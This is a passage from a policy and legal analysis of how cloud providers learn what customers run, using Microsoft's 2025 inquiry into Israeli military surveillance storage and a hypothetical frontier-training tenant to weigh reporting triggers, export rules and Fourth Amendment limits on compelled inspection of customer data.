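Microsoft opened a new inquiry on 15 August, explaining that the Guardian had made "additional and precise allegations". It hired the law firm Covington & Burling, which brought in technical consultants.

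Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, announced the first results to employees on 25 September. *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* lists material the investigators used, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and staff messages. These records supported "elements of" the Guardian's reporting, such as the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions and the storage and AI services that came with them.

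Smith said the inquiry followed two principles: Microsoft does not supply technology for mass surveillance of civilians, which its standard terms prohibit, and it does not open customers' content "in this type of investigation". He defended the second on both rights and business grounds, since customers must be able to trust the service.

Both reviews relied on staff and documents, so access to customer content cannot explain why the second succeeded. Investigators in the second review had a much narrower question to answer. They could check billing records for one ministry's storage in one country, whereas there is no obvious record that would show whether Azure had contributed to harm anywhere in a war.

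A less flattering explanation is that the first reviewers did not look hard enough. Some of the Guardian's evidence came from internal Microsoft documents, which the company could have found itself. Microsoft has published only summaries of its reviews, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

### What the files contained

Smith thanked the Guardian because some of its sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". The most important gap was the content of the files. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, released in June 2026, confirms that neither Microsoft, Covington nor any outside technical firm looked at them.

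Microsoft worded its public findings accordingly. AP reported that the inquiry had found a violation of the terms of service, but Smith wrote only that the evidence supported parts of a newspaper's account. The company seems to have been blunter in private. The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services* cites the Guardian's report that Microsoft told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had broken its terms by storing the surveillance data. If so, Microsoft inferred what the files contained from its own storage records and the accounts of the newspaper's sources. That may be enough to decide whether to keep serving a customer, but it would be weak evidence in court.

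Microsoft also gave the ministry a chance to show that it had used the disabled services properly. This was a sensible way to address the gap in Microsoft's knowledge, because the ministry knew what the files contained and could have shown Microsoft some of them voluntarily. Microsoft has not reported whether or how the ministry answered.

More evidence about the contents came from the Israeli side a year later. In October 2026, The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* described filings in the US prosecution of a man accused of taking part in the 7 October attacks. A representative of the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, had told the FBI that Israeli authorities could not retrieve the original recordings of the man's phone calls. They had lost access in September 2025, when Microsoft blocked the cloud services that held them.

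This suggests that at least some of the blocked services did contain recorded calls, but it does not establish mass surveillance, since the filings concern one suspect and 50 recordings. The episode also shows a drawback of cutting off a customer whose files nobody has examined. Microsoft could hardly have known when it blocked the services that they held evidence for a criminal trial, and the defendant is now challenging the authentication of six recordings.

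### The customer moves its data

Fifty days passed between the Guardian's report and the cut-off. After the report, the unit hastily moved data out of the Netherlands, from a store of up to 8,000 terabytes, according to Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*. Sources thought the data might be going to AWS, but neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. According to Lawfare, Israeli officials later said that the unit had expected the cut-off and made backups, and that the military had lost no operational capability. The Shin Bet's difficulty suggests that the backups were incomplete.

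In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) complained to Ireland's data-protection regulator that Microsoft had helped with the transfer, and supplied screenshots from Microsoft whistleblowers. The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland* (2025) sets out the allegation that the transfer began on 7 August, the day after the Guardian's report, and that Microsoft had raised the quotas that limit how fast a customer can move data. Microsoft opened its inquiry only on 15 August. The ICCL argues that by then the company had weakened its own ability to investigate and put the data beyond the reach of European authorities.

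Microsoft answered that customers own their data, that this customer chose to move it, and that the move "in no way impeded" the investigation. The last claim is plausible because the investigators never meant to open the files, so they lost little when the customer moved them. Microsoft still had the billing records and, presumably, any record of a quota increase.

The ICCL's point about European authorities is harder to dismiss, because a court or regulator might have ordered someone to examine data in the Netherlands or Ireland, and had less chance of doing so once the data was gone. A provider could preserve that option without reading the data, by declining to speed up an unusual export or by keeping a sealed copy until an authority decides what to do. It would need a contractual right to do either and, in Europe, a legal basis for keeping the copy.

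Microsoft also declined to tell AP how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance work to one of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. Hossam Nasr, an organiser of the employee campaign No Azure for Apartheid, objected that the company had disabled a small subset of services for a single unit and left most of the military's contract in place.

### Reforms aimed at staff

Microsoft closed the inquiry on 4 June 2026 with its factual findings unchanged and announced five reforms, according to *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026). The company is strengthening the reviews it does before signing national-security contracts, and will revisit its policies when a conflict or a project changes. It is also examining how it oversees employees with security clearances in some countries outside the United States. The other two reforms give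 employees more guidance on acceptable use and a new channel, Trusted Technology Review, for reporting concerns anonymously.

These changes mostly concern what Microsoft's own employees know and whether they pass it on, and none gives the company a new way to observe what customers do on Azure. That emphasis makes sense if the local staff knew more than headquarters did. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that employees of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to learn exactly what the unit was storing, but that the unit had told them it was running out of space for audio files. The source said "you don't have to be a genius" to work out the rest. Searching company records will not reveal suspicions that employees never wrote down, and an employee with a foreign security clearance may be unsure what they can lawfully tell a manager in another country.

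The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) cites a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes that Microsoft investigated whether the subsidiary was open enough with headquarters. The subsidiary's head and several managers left the company. Microsoft did not mention this in its June summary, though the digital-rights group EFF had already complained that the public should not have to infer how the departures related to the inquiry. In May, EFF and four other organisations had asked Microsoft to publish its findings. A shareholder proposal on human-rights checks failed but won 26% of the vote, according to the Business & Human Rights Centre's *International law experts caution Microsoft of potential civil and criminal liability*.

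### Two customers that AWS cut off

AWS has also cut off customers on evidence from outside their accounts. In July 2021 Amnesty International published a forensic study of phones infected with Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. Amnesty had found evidence that infected phones had communicated with servers behind CloudFront, an AWS service for delivering web content. AWS then shut down infrastructure and accounts linked to NSO. The news site Motherboard had reported a year earlier that NSO was using Amazon's servers, but Amazon did not respond publicly.

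Amnesty's evidence was easier to act on than the Guardian's. Spyware has to communicate with the phones it infects, so researchers could examine victims' phones and trace the connections to particular servers, which AWS could match to its customer records. An archive of recorded calls does not have to connect to any device outside the organisation that uses it.

In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS suspended the social network Parler, citing 98 posts that it said encouraged violence. Parler's users had published the posts, so AWS could read them as anyone could. Parler sued, and a federal judge refused to order AWS to restore the service.

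An AI developer that releases a model also creates public evidence, because anyone can test what the model will do. A model that is still in training or used only internally is more like Unit 8200's archive, because outsiders have to rely on an insider to describe it.

### If someone accused the hypothetical tenant

Suppose a former employee of the hypothetical tenant tells a newspaper that the tenant's "scientific simulation" is really a language model training run, which began in March on all 40,000 chips. The provider can check the date and the number of chips against its bills within hours. It can compare the cluster's power and network readings with those of known training runs, which would be better evidence about the type of work than Microsoft could get from storage bills. It can also interview its sales and support staff and search their correspondence with the tenant, though a contract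 like OpenAI's with CoreWeave may treat some of that correspondence as confidential and limit how the provider uses it.

These steps could support or refute the employee's claim about scale, and perhaps the claim about training. If the employee also alleges that the tenant is designing the model to help make weapons, the provider would have to look beyond its own records to the employee's account, documents the employee kept, or the tenant's explanation. The employee and the tenant may each have a reason to mislead, so the provider should ask for details it can check.

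The provider would also have much less time than Microsoft took. A checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights, including everything needed to resume training, is about 15 terabytes. The tenant could send that to another provider over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in under four hours. If the provider writes to the tenant before deciding what to do, the tenant may have moved the model by the time the provider acts.

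Microsoft needed outside sources largely because its terms prohibit using its services for a particular purpose, mass surveillance, and storing large amounts of audio does not by itself breach them. Regulators writing rules for AI training can avoid some of that difficulty by basing duties on the number of chips or operations used. If a duty depends on what the model is for, the provider will need informants, and the rule should protect employees who come forward, whether they work for the developer or the cloud company.

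## Deciding when a provider knows enough to report

Microsoft decided for itself how much evidence it needed before it disabled the Israeli military's services. A reporting mandate, which is a legal duty to tell an authority about specified customers or activity, takes part of that decision away from the provider. Its drafters have to state how much a provider must know before it has to report. Providers will seldom report anyone if they must first be nearly certain. If therule requires very little evidence, they will report most of their large customers or start opening customers' files to protect themselves.

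### Four possible triggers

Suppose a law requires cloud providers to report any tenant that is training a frontier model, and a tenant has rented 40,000 chips for what it calls "scientific simulation".

Under an actual-knowledge trigger, the provider must report only if it knows that the tenant is training a frontier model, perhaps because one of the tenant's engineers said so on a support call. A reason-to-know trigger also covers a provider that did not realise this but had facts from which a sensible company would have worked it out. Wilful blindness means the provider strongly suspected the truth and took steps to avoid confirming it. Under strict liability, a provider that does not report a tenant's training of a frontier model has broken the law, whatever it knew or suspected.

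Strict liability is harsh when the provider cannot reliably discover the fact it must report. A provider that could be fined for mistaking a training run for a simulation would want the right to read its customers' code. Strict liability for failing to report a 40,000-chip order is much easier to justify, because the provider only has to check its own invoices.

A reporting rule triggered by knowledge must also specify whose knowledge counts. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by cashing several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not filed the reports that federal law requires for such sums. The federal appeals court in Boston let the jury combine what different employees knew. Other courts have been wary of this approach. Combining employees' knowledge would matter to a cloud company whose sales staff had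 heard about a tenant's language model and whose network engineers had seen the traffic.

### Wilful blindness and the copied deep fryer

The leading American definition of wilful blindness comes from a patent dispute. The French company SEB sold a deep fryer with a cool outer surface. As the law firm Foley's *Supreme Court Says Willful Blindness Can Satisfy Knowledge Requirement For Induced Infringment* recounts, the Hong Kong manufacturer Pentalpha, a subsidiary of Global-Tech, bought one and copied everything except its cosmetic features. Pentalpha then asked an American patent attorney whether it had the right to use the design, without mentioning the copying.

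SEB had to prove that Pentalpha knew it was encouraging others to infringe a patent. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances* decision of 2011, the justices held that wilful blindness could satisfy that requirement. It has two parts:

1. The defendant must believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists.
2. The defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact.

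The Court reasoned, in a passage that the law firm Day Pitney quotes, that people who know enough to shield themselves from direct proof "in effect have actual knowledge". Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not widen a statute by analogy. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) noted that the ruling could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge. The ruling would therefore probably influence how courts read an AI reporting law.

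The test is harder to meet than the tests for recklessness or negligence. A provider that has never thought about what its tenants are training has no belief about it and has not avoided learning anything. A provider would probably meet both parts of the test if an engineer told a manager that the hypothetical tenant's cluster was almost certainly training a language model, and the manager then ordered staff to stop collecting the cluster's power readings.

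### Abuse images and other illegal content

Under section 2258A of the US federal criminal code, a provider that gains actual knowledge of an apparent offence involving child sexual abuse images must report it to the child-protection centre NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible. The duty covers remote computing services, and therefore cloud companies. A very large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first violation. The section expressly does not require providers to monitor customers or search for such images, and the constitutional limits on compelled searches are one reason not to add such a requirement.

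Congress also added matching exceptions to the Stored Communications Act's limits on disclosure, as it would have to do for an AI reporting law.

The EU's Digital Services Act uses knowledge mainly to decide when a hosting company loses its immunity. Under Article 6, a host is not liable for illegal material that a customer stores unless the host actually knows about it. For damages claims, awareness of facts that make the illegality apparent is enough. A host that gains such knowledge stays immune if it quickly removes or blocks the material. Article 8 bans general duties to monitor or to look for signs of illegal activity. Under Article 7, a host does not lose its immunity merely because it investigates voluntarily and in good faith.

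Article 18 adds a narrow duty to report. A host must promptly inform the authorities when it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The duty would apply if an engineer came across a tenant's plan to release a pathogen. It would not apply to an ordinary frontier training run, because training a large model is not in itself a crime.

### When knowledge creates no liability

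In March 2026 the US Supreme Court considered the case of Cox, an internet provider that knew its customers were infringing copyright. Sony and other music companies had used more than 163,000 infringement notices to argue that Cox knowingly kept repeat infringers as customers, even though it cut off people who did not pay. A jury awarded them $1 billion, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026).

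The Supreme Court reversed the finding of contributory liability. Crouch (2026) explains in *Knowledge Isn't Enough* that an internet provider is not liable simply because it knows about infringement and continues to provide service. It is liable only if it induced the infringement or provided a service tailored to it. AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision* (2026) reports that all nine justices agreed on the outcome, but that Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, would have left room for other forms of secondary liability.

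*Cox* applies fairly directly to a tenant that trains its model on pirated books. A cloud provider that learned of the piracy and kept renting out the machines would have a strong defence against a contributory infringement claim. The decision neither interprets other statutes nor limits Congress's power to create a reporting duty. But it suggests that general liability law can't be relied on to make providers act on what they know, so a government that wants reports about AI training will have to pass a law requiring them.

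### High probability in export law

US export rules set a lower bar than *Global-Tech*, which requires a deliberate act of avoidance. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. BIS may infer that awareness from a company's wilful avoidance of facts or from its conscious disregard of facts it has, so an exporter that ignores a warning it has already received can meet the definition.

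Under BIS's guidance, an exporter generally has no duty to verify what its customer says unless there are warning signs, or "red flags". If there are, it has to resolve them, and it must not discourage customers or staff from supplying awkward information, a practice BIS calls self-blinding.

In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied these ideas to cloud computing. Its *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) warned that supplying advanced chips to a cloud provider may require a licence if the supplier has knowledge that the provider will use them to train AI models for a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and that the models will serve a military-intelligence purpose or help to produce weapons of mass destruction. The warning also covered Americans who support such training, and transfers of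 chips that a cloud provider already has.

A provider can investigate who owns a customer but will seldom know what a model is for, so the accompanying guidance gave companies indirect evidence to check. Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security released industry guidance on preventing diversion* lists incorporation dates, ownership structures and data-centre capabilities as examples. Exporters should look harder at data centres able to power more than 10 megawatts of servers containing advanced chips, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*. The hypothetical tenant's 40,000 chips alone could draw about 28 megawatts.

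Lawyers advising the industry expected BIS to rely on the wider meaning of knowledge. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* describes the guidance as preparation for cases based on awareness of a high probability. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* treats training for a Chinese customer as a red flag that might support enforcement if a company ignored it.

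### The 2024 proposal to report foreign training runs

None of those export rules requires reporting of AI training. The United States came closest to such a requirement in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities and report some of those customers' training runs. A provider would have had 15 days to report after learning of a transaction that could result in a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber use, such as finding software vulnerabilities or automating phishing.

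Commerce would have published technical conditions, and a model that met them would have counted as having the potential for hacking, so the provider would not have had to judge this itself. Until then, Executive Order 14110, the 2023 order behind this part of the proposal, set a temporary test. The test covered models that needed more than 10²⁶ operations and were trained on a cluster within one data centre with a peak speed of 10²⁰ operations a second.

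Using computing power as a stand-in for danger made the duty workable, but the two thresholds were poorly matched. The hypothetical tenant's cluster could meet the first condition but was too slow for the second, which would have required about 101,000 H100s. A foreign tenant could therefore have told its provider that it was training a frontier model on that cluster and still fallen outside the temporary test.

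The proposed reports would also have covered matters that providers cannot see from outside, including the customer's training practices and how it protected its model weights, so a provider would have had to ask the customer about them.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had issued a final rule, so the AI reporting duty lost its legal basis. The identity checks rested on a different order, which Trump had signed in January 2021 and left in place.

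### The November 2026 rule and the bills in Congress

Commerce has since shifted its focus from the reporting of training runs to the licensing of chips. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS took the position in 2009, and reaffirmed it in 2014, that cloud computing is not an export, which let Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy.

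The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, narrows that gap. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they have knowledge that it will supply significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another covered country. If a data centre starts supplying such customers later, its owner or operator may need a licence. Data centres already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get one.

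The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance" across a data centre or a group of linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS calculates a chip's score by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Over 90 days, at the 34% utilisation that Heim and colleagues assume, they would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fiftieth of the old 10²⁶ threshold.

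If the hypothetical tenant had a Chinese parent and its machines were in Malaysia, it would exceed the limit about 53 times over. The data centre would need a licence even if the tenant really were running simulations, because the rule depends on ownership and capacity. A provider can look for both in its own records, and no longer has to guess whether a model has a military purpose.

One exemption from the rule covers commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. To rely on it, a provider needs some evidence that the customer's workload is a recommender system and nothing else. If the customer uses encrypted machines, that evidence may be little more than a signed statement.

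The rule regulates exports and later transfers of chips, so it appears not to cover a Chinese company renting machines that have never left the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate such remote access. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate had not voted on it by the end of July, when Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) gave it a meaningful chance of becoming law, possibly as part of the annual defence bill. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think-tank brief, argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

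The House text, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), covers remote access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". Negligence is a much lower standard than awareness of a high probability. But read literally, those words describe how the foreign customer gains access, and it is unclear how they would apply to the provider. BIS would have to settle that in its regulations. The bill leaves the standard for criminal liability unchanged.

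The main AI safety bills of 2026 focus on developers. The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July would require them to publish information about their models, undergo independent audits and report incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. None had become law by early December. A cloud company that trains its own frontier models could have duties under these bills as a developer, but those duties are different from a duty to report its tenants.

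### Does a knowledge trigger reward ignorance?

The main objection to any of these knowledge standards is that a provider can avoid the duty by not looking. Reports of child abuse images suggest that the problem is real. In 2023 Apple made 267 reports to NCMEC, while Google made about 1.47 million. Much of the gap reflects Google's decision to scan, which the law allowed but did not require. The two companies also run different services, so the figures do not measure how much abuse each one hosted.

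A provider of AI computing would face the same incentive. If it runs a classifier on its power readings and gets a flag, it has a fact that a prosecutor could later use, which a competitor can avoid by never building the classifier. The doctrine of wilful blindness does little to correct this incentive, because a company that decides early not to analyse any customer's telemetry may never form a belief about a particular tenant.

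The incentive is weaker for the largest orders, because the provider will know about them anyway. It can still avoid learning what the machines are doing.

A classifier's flag also does not by itself establish that a provider knows. If half of the flags are false, one flag hardly amounts to awareness of a high probability. The argument that the provider knew becomes much stronger if it first filters out customers with too few chips and 86% of the remaining flags are correct. Better monitoring therefore increases a provider's legal exposure, even though the law is meant to promote safety.

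Lawmakers could reduce the problem in two ways without requiring providers to open customer files. They could copy Article 7 of the Digital Services Act and protect providers that investigate in good faith, including those that question a flagged tenant and accept a reasonable answer. They could also treat a provider as knowing whatever its identity and billing records contain, and require it to keep those records.

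### Could selling confidential computing count as wilful blindness?

Offering confidential computing, which keeps the provider from reading a tenant's code, would usually not count as willful blindness under *Global-Tech*, though a prosecutor might describe it as a way to avoid learning the truth. Offering encrypted machines to every customer does not mean the provider believes that a particular tenant is training a frontier model. The provider also has a more obvious reason to offer them than avoiding knowledge, since hospitals and banks buy the same protection against thieves and dishonest staff.

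Whether an act counts as deliberate avoidance depends partly on its purpose. In *Global-Tech*, the Court could see no reason for Pentalpha to hide the copying from its attorney except to be able to deny knowledge later. Encrypting medical records has other obvious purposes. *Cox* offers some support by analogy, because the Court distinguished a service with substantial lawful uses from one tailored to wrongdoing.

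The provider's conduct towards one tenant could change the answer. If its staff already suspected that the "scientific simulation" was a training run, and a manager urged the tenant to move to confidential machines so that nobody would have to find out, the product's security purpose would not explain that advice. It also would not explain why a provider advertised its encrypted clusters as a way to escape reporting rules.

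Encryption is also a poor excuse for ignoring what the provider can still see, such as the bill and the power readings. Under the export definition of knowledge, consciously disregarding those facts could count as knowing.

A request for confidential computing should not count as a warning sign by itself. Too many ordinary customers have good reasons to ask for it, and providers might respond to such a rule by discouraging a product that protects those customers.

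### Thresholds, warning signs and declarations

A law can avoid much of the dispute over what a provider knew by requiring providers to report every tenant above a fixed size. The provider then does not need a classifier or a judgment about the tenant's intentions, and it gains nothing by staying ignorant of what the tenant is doing. However, the threshold will cover innocent customers, efficient developers may train capable models below it, and tenants can split their orders to stay under it. Banks have long dealt with similar splitting because they must report cash transactions above $10,000, whether or not they suspect the customer. Congress made it a crime to break up a transaction to avoid the report.

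Banks must also report many smaller transactions that they know, suspect or have reason to suspect are linked to crime. A similar second duty for cloud providers would depend on listed warning signs. These might include a new company with no visible source of money, an owner who cannot be traced, several related accounts just below the threshold, or power readings that don't match the declared use. Honest providers would be more certain of what to report with a list than under a general duty to be suspicious. But dishonest tenants could learn from the list what to avoid, so the regulator would have to revise it and perhaps keep some signs confidential.

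Customer declarations would require a tenant to state who ultimately owns it, what it will run and how many operations it expects to use, and to promise to update the statement if its plans change. Companies worried about the May 2025 export guidance already have a reason to seek similar statements. A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule Rescinded* says the guidance advises them to get assurances that end users will not use the chips for a prohibited purpose. A declaration will not stop a tenant determined to lie, but a false one can expose the tenant to penalties and gives the provider a specific claim to compare with its telemetry.

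The most workable approach is to require providers to file an initial report, with the tenant's declaration attached, when an order reaches a fixed threshold, and to follow up on listed warning signs. The threshold addresses providers' incentive not to look into customers' workloads. The warning signs matter mainly for smaller orders and for tenants whose declarations turn out to be doubtful. Strict liability should apply only to the threshold report, because providers can always comply with that requirement.

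Suppose the tenant signs its contract in January. By February, its power readings are consistent with model training. The provider asks for an explanation, and the tenant says only that its work is confidential.

| Trigger | If the tenant is training a frontier model | If it really is running simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | No report unless the tenant or an insider confirms it | No report |
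| Wilful blindness | A report is due only if staff strongly suspect training and avoid confirming it | No report |
| Awareness of high probability | A report is probably due in February | The provider may report by mistake |
| Strict liability for unreported training | A report is due when training starts, whatever the provider knows | None is due, but a cautious provider files one |
| Fixed size threshold | A report is due in January | The same report is due |
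| Listed warning signs | A report is due in February if the list includes contradictory power readings | The same report may be due |
| Customer declaration | The provider receives a false statement in January and has reason to doubt it in February | The statement is true, and the tenant may have to support it with evidence |

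## Writing an inspection mandate that survives US constitutional challenge

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government and usually requires officials to get a warrant before searching for evidence of a crime. It does not restrict private companies, so a cloud provider that opens a tenant's files to protect its own business may breach its contract but does not violate the Constitution. If a law orders the provider to open them, the provider is searching on the government's behalf, and the Fourth Amendment applies to it much as it would to the police. A reporting duty can therefore fail in court because of what it makes the provider inspect, even if the duty has a sensible trigger.

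In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) concludes that the government can probably require providers to report objective usage figures, but that forcing them to open encrypted customer data may be an unconstitutional search. Lu also argues that an order to build decryption tools would probably violate the First Amendment's protection of speech.

### When a company searches for the government

The Supreme Court has not set a clear test for when a private company becomes a government agent, and the federal appeals courts have written their own tests.

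In *United States v. Miller* (2020), Google's software had found known child-abuse images in a man's email account. The Sixth Circuit held that Google had acted as a private party, because federal law required it to report such images but not to look for them.

*United States v. Ackerman* (Tenth Circuit, 2016) concerned the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives providers' reports of child sexual abuse material. Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote that NCMEC was a government body or at least a government agent, largely because Congress had given it special powers and duties. He added that a government agent can have motives of its own. Congress therefore could not avoid the Fourth Amendment by setting up a nominally private clearinghouse to open tenants' files.

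The first two columns below follow Lu's account of the main tests. The third applies them to a law that orders providers to search customers' code.

| Circuit | What the court asks | Would the search count as the government's? |
|---|---|---|
| Sixth and Eighth | Did the company perform a public function, act under compulsion or cooperate with officials? One "yes" is enough | Yes, because the law compels it |
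| Fifth, Ninth and Eleventh | Did officials know of the search and accept it, and did the company mean to help them rather than itself? | Very probably |
| First | How far did officials prompt or control the search, and whose interests did the company mainly serve? | Very probably |

Courts have accepted thin evidence that a company had its own reasons to search. In *United States v. Bebris* (2021), Facebook needed little more than a statement that it had an independent business purpose. A cloud provider could likewise say that it was enforcing its acceptable-use policy. But Lu points out that no leading provider is publicly known to examine the models its customers train. A provider that started doing so just after a law required it would struggle to show that it had its own reasons.

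A search may count as government action even if the law makes it optional. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules required railways to test crews for drugs after serious accidents and permitted tests in some other situations. The Supreme Court treated even the optional tests as government action because the rules overrode conflicting contracts and gave officials access to the results. A law that protects providers who investigate in good faith should therefore not also override their privacy promises to customers and request their findings.

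The Court then upheld the warrantless railway tests because they served public safety rather than ordinary policing. Lu considers private searches, third-party records and consent, but not this line of cases. A compelled search is not automatically unlawful, and a government defending one would probably start with *Skinner*.

### Opening what only software has flagged

After a company has searched privately, officials may repeat its search without a warrant but generally may not go further. The rule comes from *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), in which FedEx employees opened a damaged package, found white powder and called federal agents. The agents could look again because a second look was virtually certain to reveal nothing new.

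Appeals courts disagree about how this rule applies when software matches a customer's file to a known abuse image and no employee opens the file. The Fifth Circuit in *United States v. Reddick* (2018) and the Sixth in *Miller* let the police open the file without a warrant. The Eleventh Circuit agreed in *United States v. Brillhart* (July 2026). A Google employee had already viewed an identical image in another account, so the officer who opened Brillhart's copy learned nothing important that Google did not know.

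Three other courts require a warrant: the Ninth Circuit in *United States v. Luke Wilson* (2021), the Second Circuit in *United States v. Maher* (2024) and the Fourth Circuit in *United States v. Lowers* (March 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Cloud File Search Needs Warrant, Circuit Says in Widening Split* (2026) reports that the Fourth Circuit compared files in a cloud account to papers in a filing cabinet.

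All six cases involved exact matches. The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Johnson* (2026) concerned Google software that also flags videos resembling known ones. The judges knew of no court that had let police rely on an inexact match, and they declined to allow it.

An automated training alert is much further from *Jacobsen* than an inexact video match. A classifier that flags the hypothetical tenant's 40,000-chip cluster has compared the cluster's power readings with those of other jobs, and nobody has seen the tenant's code or anything identical to it. An official who opened the code would learn much that the provider did not know. The alert may also be a false alarm. The defendant in *Miller* did not dispute that Google's matching was reliable, but a tenant flagged by a new classifier would dispute the classifier's reliability.

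If officials obtained the alert lawfully, they could still use it to apply for a warrant. They would need to show only a "fair probability" that the search would find evidence of a crime. Training a large model is not a crime, so the application would need to allege one, such as a false declaration or an export violation. Congress could instead create an inspection warrant for regulators. The Supreme Court approved such warrants for housing inspectors in *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), and let judges issue them under reasonable inspection standards without suspicion of a particular building.

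Courts sometimes let prosecutors use evidence that officials obtained without a required warrant, as in *Johnson* and *Lowers*. But a federal judge in Wisconsin refused to excuse a similar search in 2025, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Eastern District holds that investigators violated 4th Amendment* (2025). Suppression matters less to a regulator seeking information about a training run than to a prosecutor seeking a conviction. A lawsuit that blocks the whole inspection programme is a greater risk to the regulator.

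### Usage records and files after *Chatrie*

A mandate that covers only the provider's own records is easier to defend because of the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a telephone customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the numbers he dialled, because he had given them to the phone company. The Court had ruled similarly on bank records in 1976. Lu reasons that the same rule probably covers the quantity of computing a tenant buys and the provider's usage logs.

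In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit held that customers could reasonably expect privacy in the contents of emails stored with their internet provider, even though the provider's terms allowed it to access them.

The Supreme Court has since narrowed the third-party doctrine twice. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police had searched a man by obtaining seven days of his phone's location records from wireless carriers. In June 2026, *Chatrie v. United States* extended this to two hours of location data that Google had stored for a suspected bank robber. Justice Kagan, writing for five justices, said the doctrine did not apply because the data were extremely revealing and phone users do not share them with Google in the ordinary sense. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result on other grounds, and three justices dissented.

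*Chatrie*, decided after Lu wrote, strengthens the argument about customer files. The majority compared location data to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when stored on Google's servers. A developer's training code seems to deserve no less protection than its documents, at least from a warrantless demand in a criminal investigation.

The ruling's reach beyond files is less certain. According to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, it discards the third-party doctrine for a wide range of digital services. TeachPrivacy, a privacy blog, finds the Court's reasoning hard to reconcile with the older cases, since bank accounts and telephones were also indispensable. Lower courts had not abandoned the doctrine before *Chatrie*. Fallon, a lawyer at the firm Robinson+Cole, notes that Pennsylvania's highest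 court applied similar principles to unprotected Google searches in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025).

Billing records still look safe to demand. An invoice for 40,000 chips contains no information about anyone's movements or private life, and the provider creates it for its own business. The tenant is also a company, and the Supreme Court said in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) that corporations cannot claim the same right to privacy as individuals.

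Telemetry is a closer question. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Court held that police searched a house when they pointed a thermal imager at it. A tenant could argue that power readings reveal its computing work in much the same way. In the nearest case, *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the Seventh Circuit held that a city-owned utility searched homes by recording their electricity use every 15 minutes. It still upheld the programme, because the city wanted the data to run its grid and not to prosecute anyone. Both cases concerned homes, whereas a cloud provider measures its own machines in its own building. Even so, a drafter should require no finer readings than the purpose needs and restrict their use in criminal cases.

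Justice Gorsuch would ask whether the data were the customer's property. He looked partly to Google's terms, which described location history as the user's information and let the user edit, export and delete it. Under that approach, the definitions in cloud contracts could affect what the Constitution protects. AWS's definition of "Your Content" would help a tenant claim protection for its code and model weights, but probably not for AWS's power readings.

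### Encryption and the terms of service

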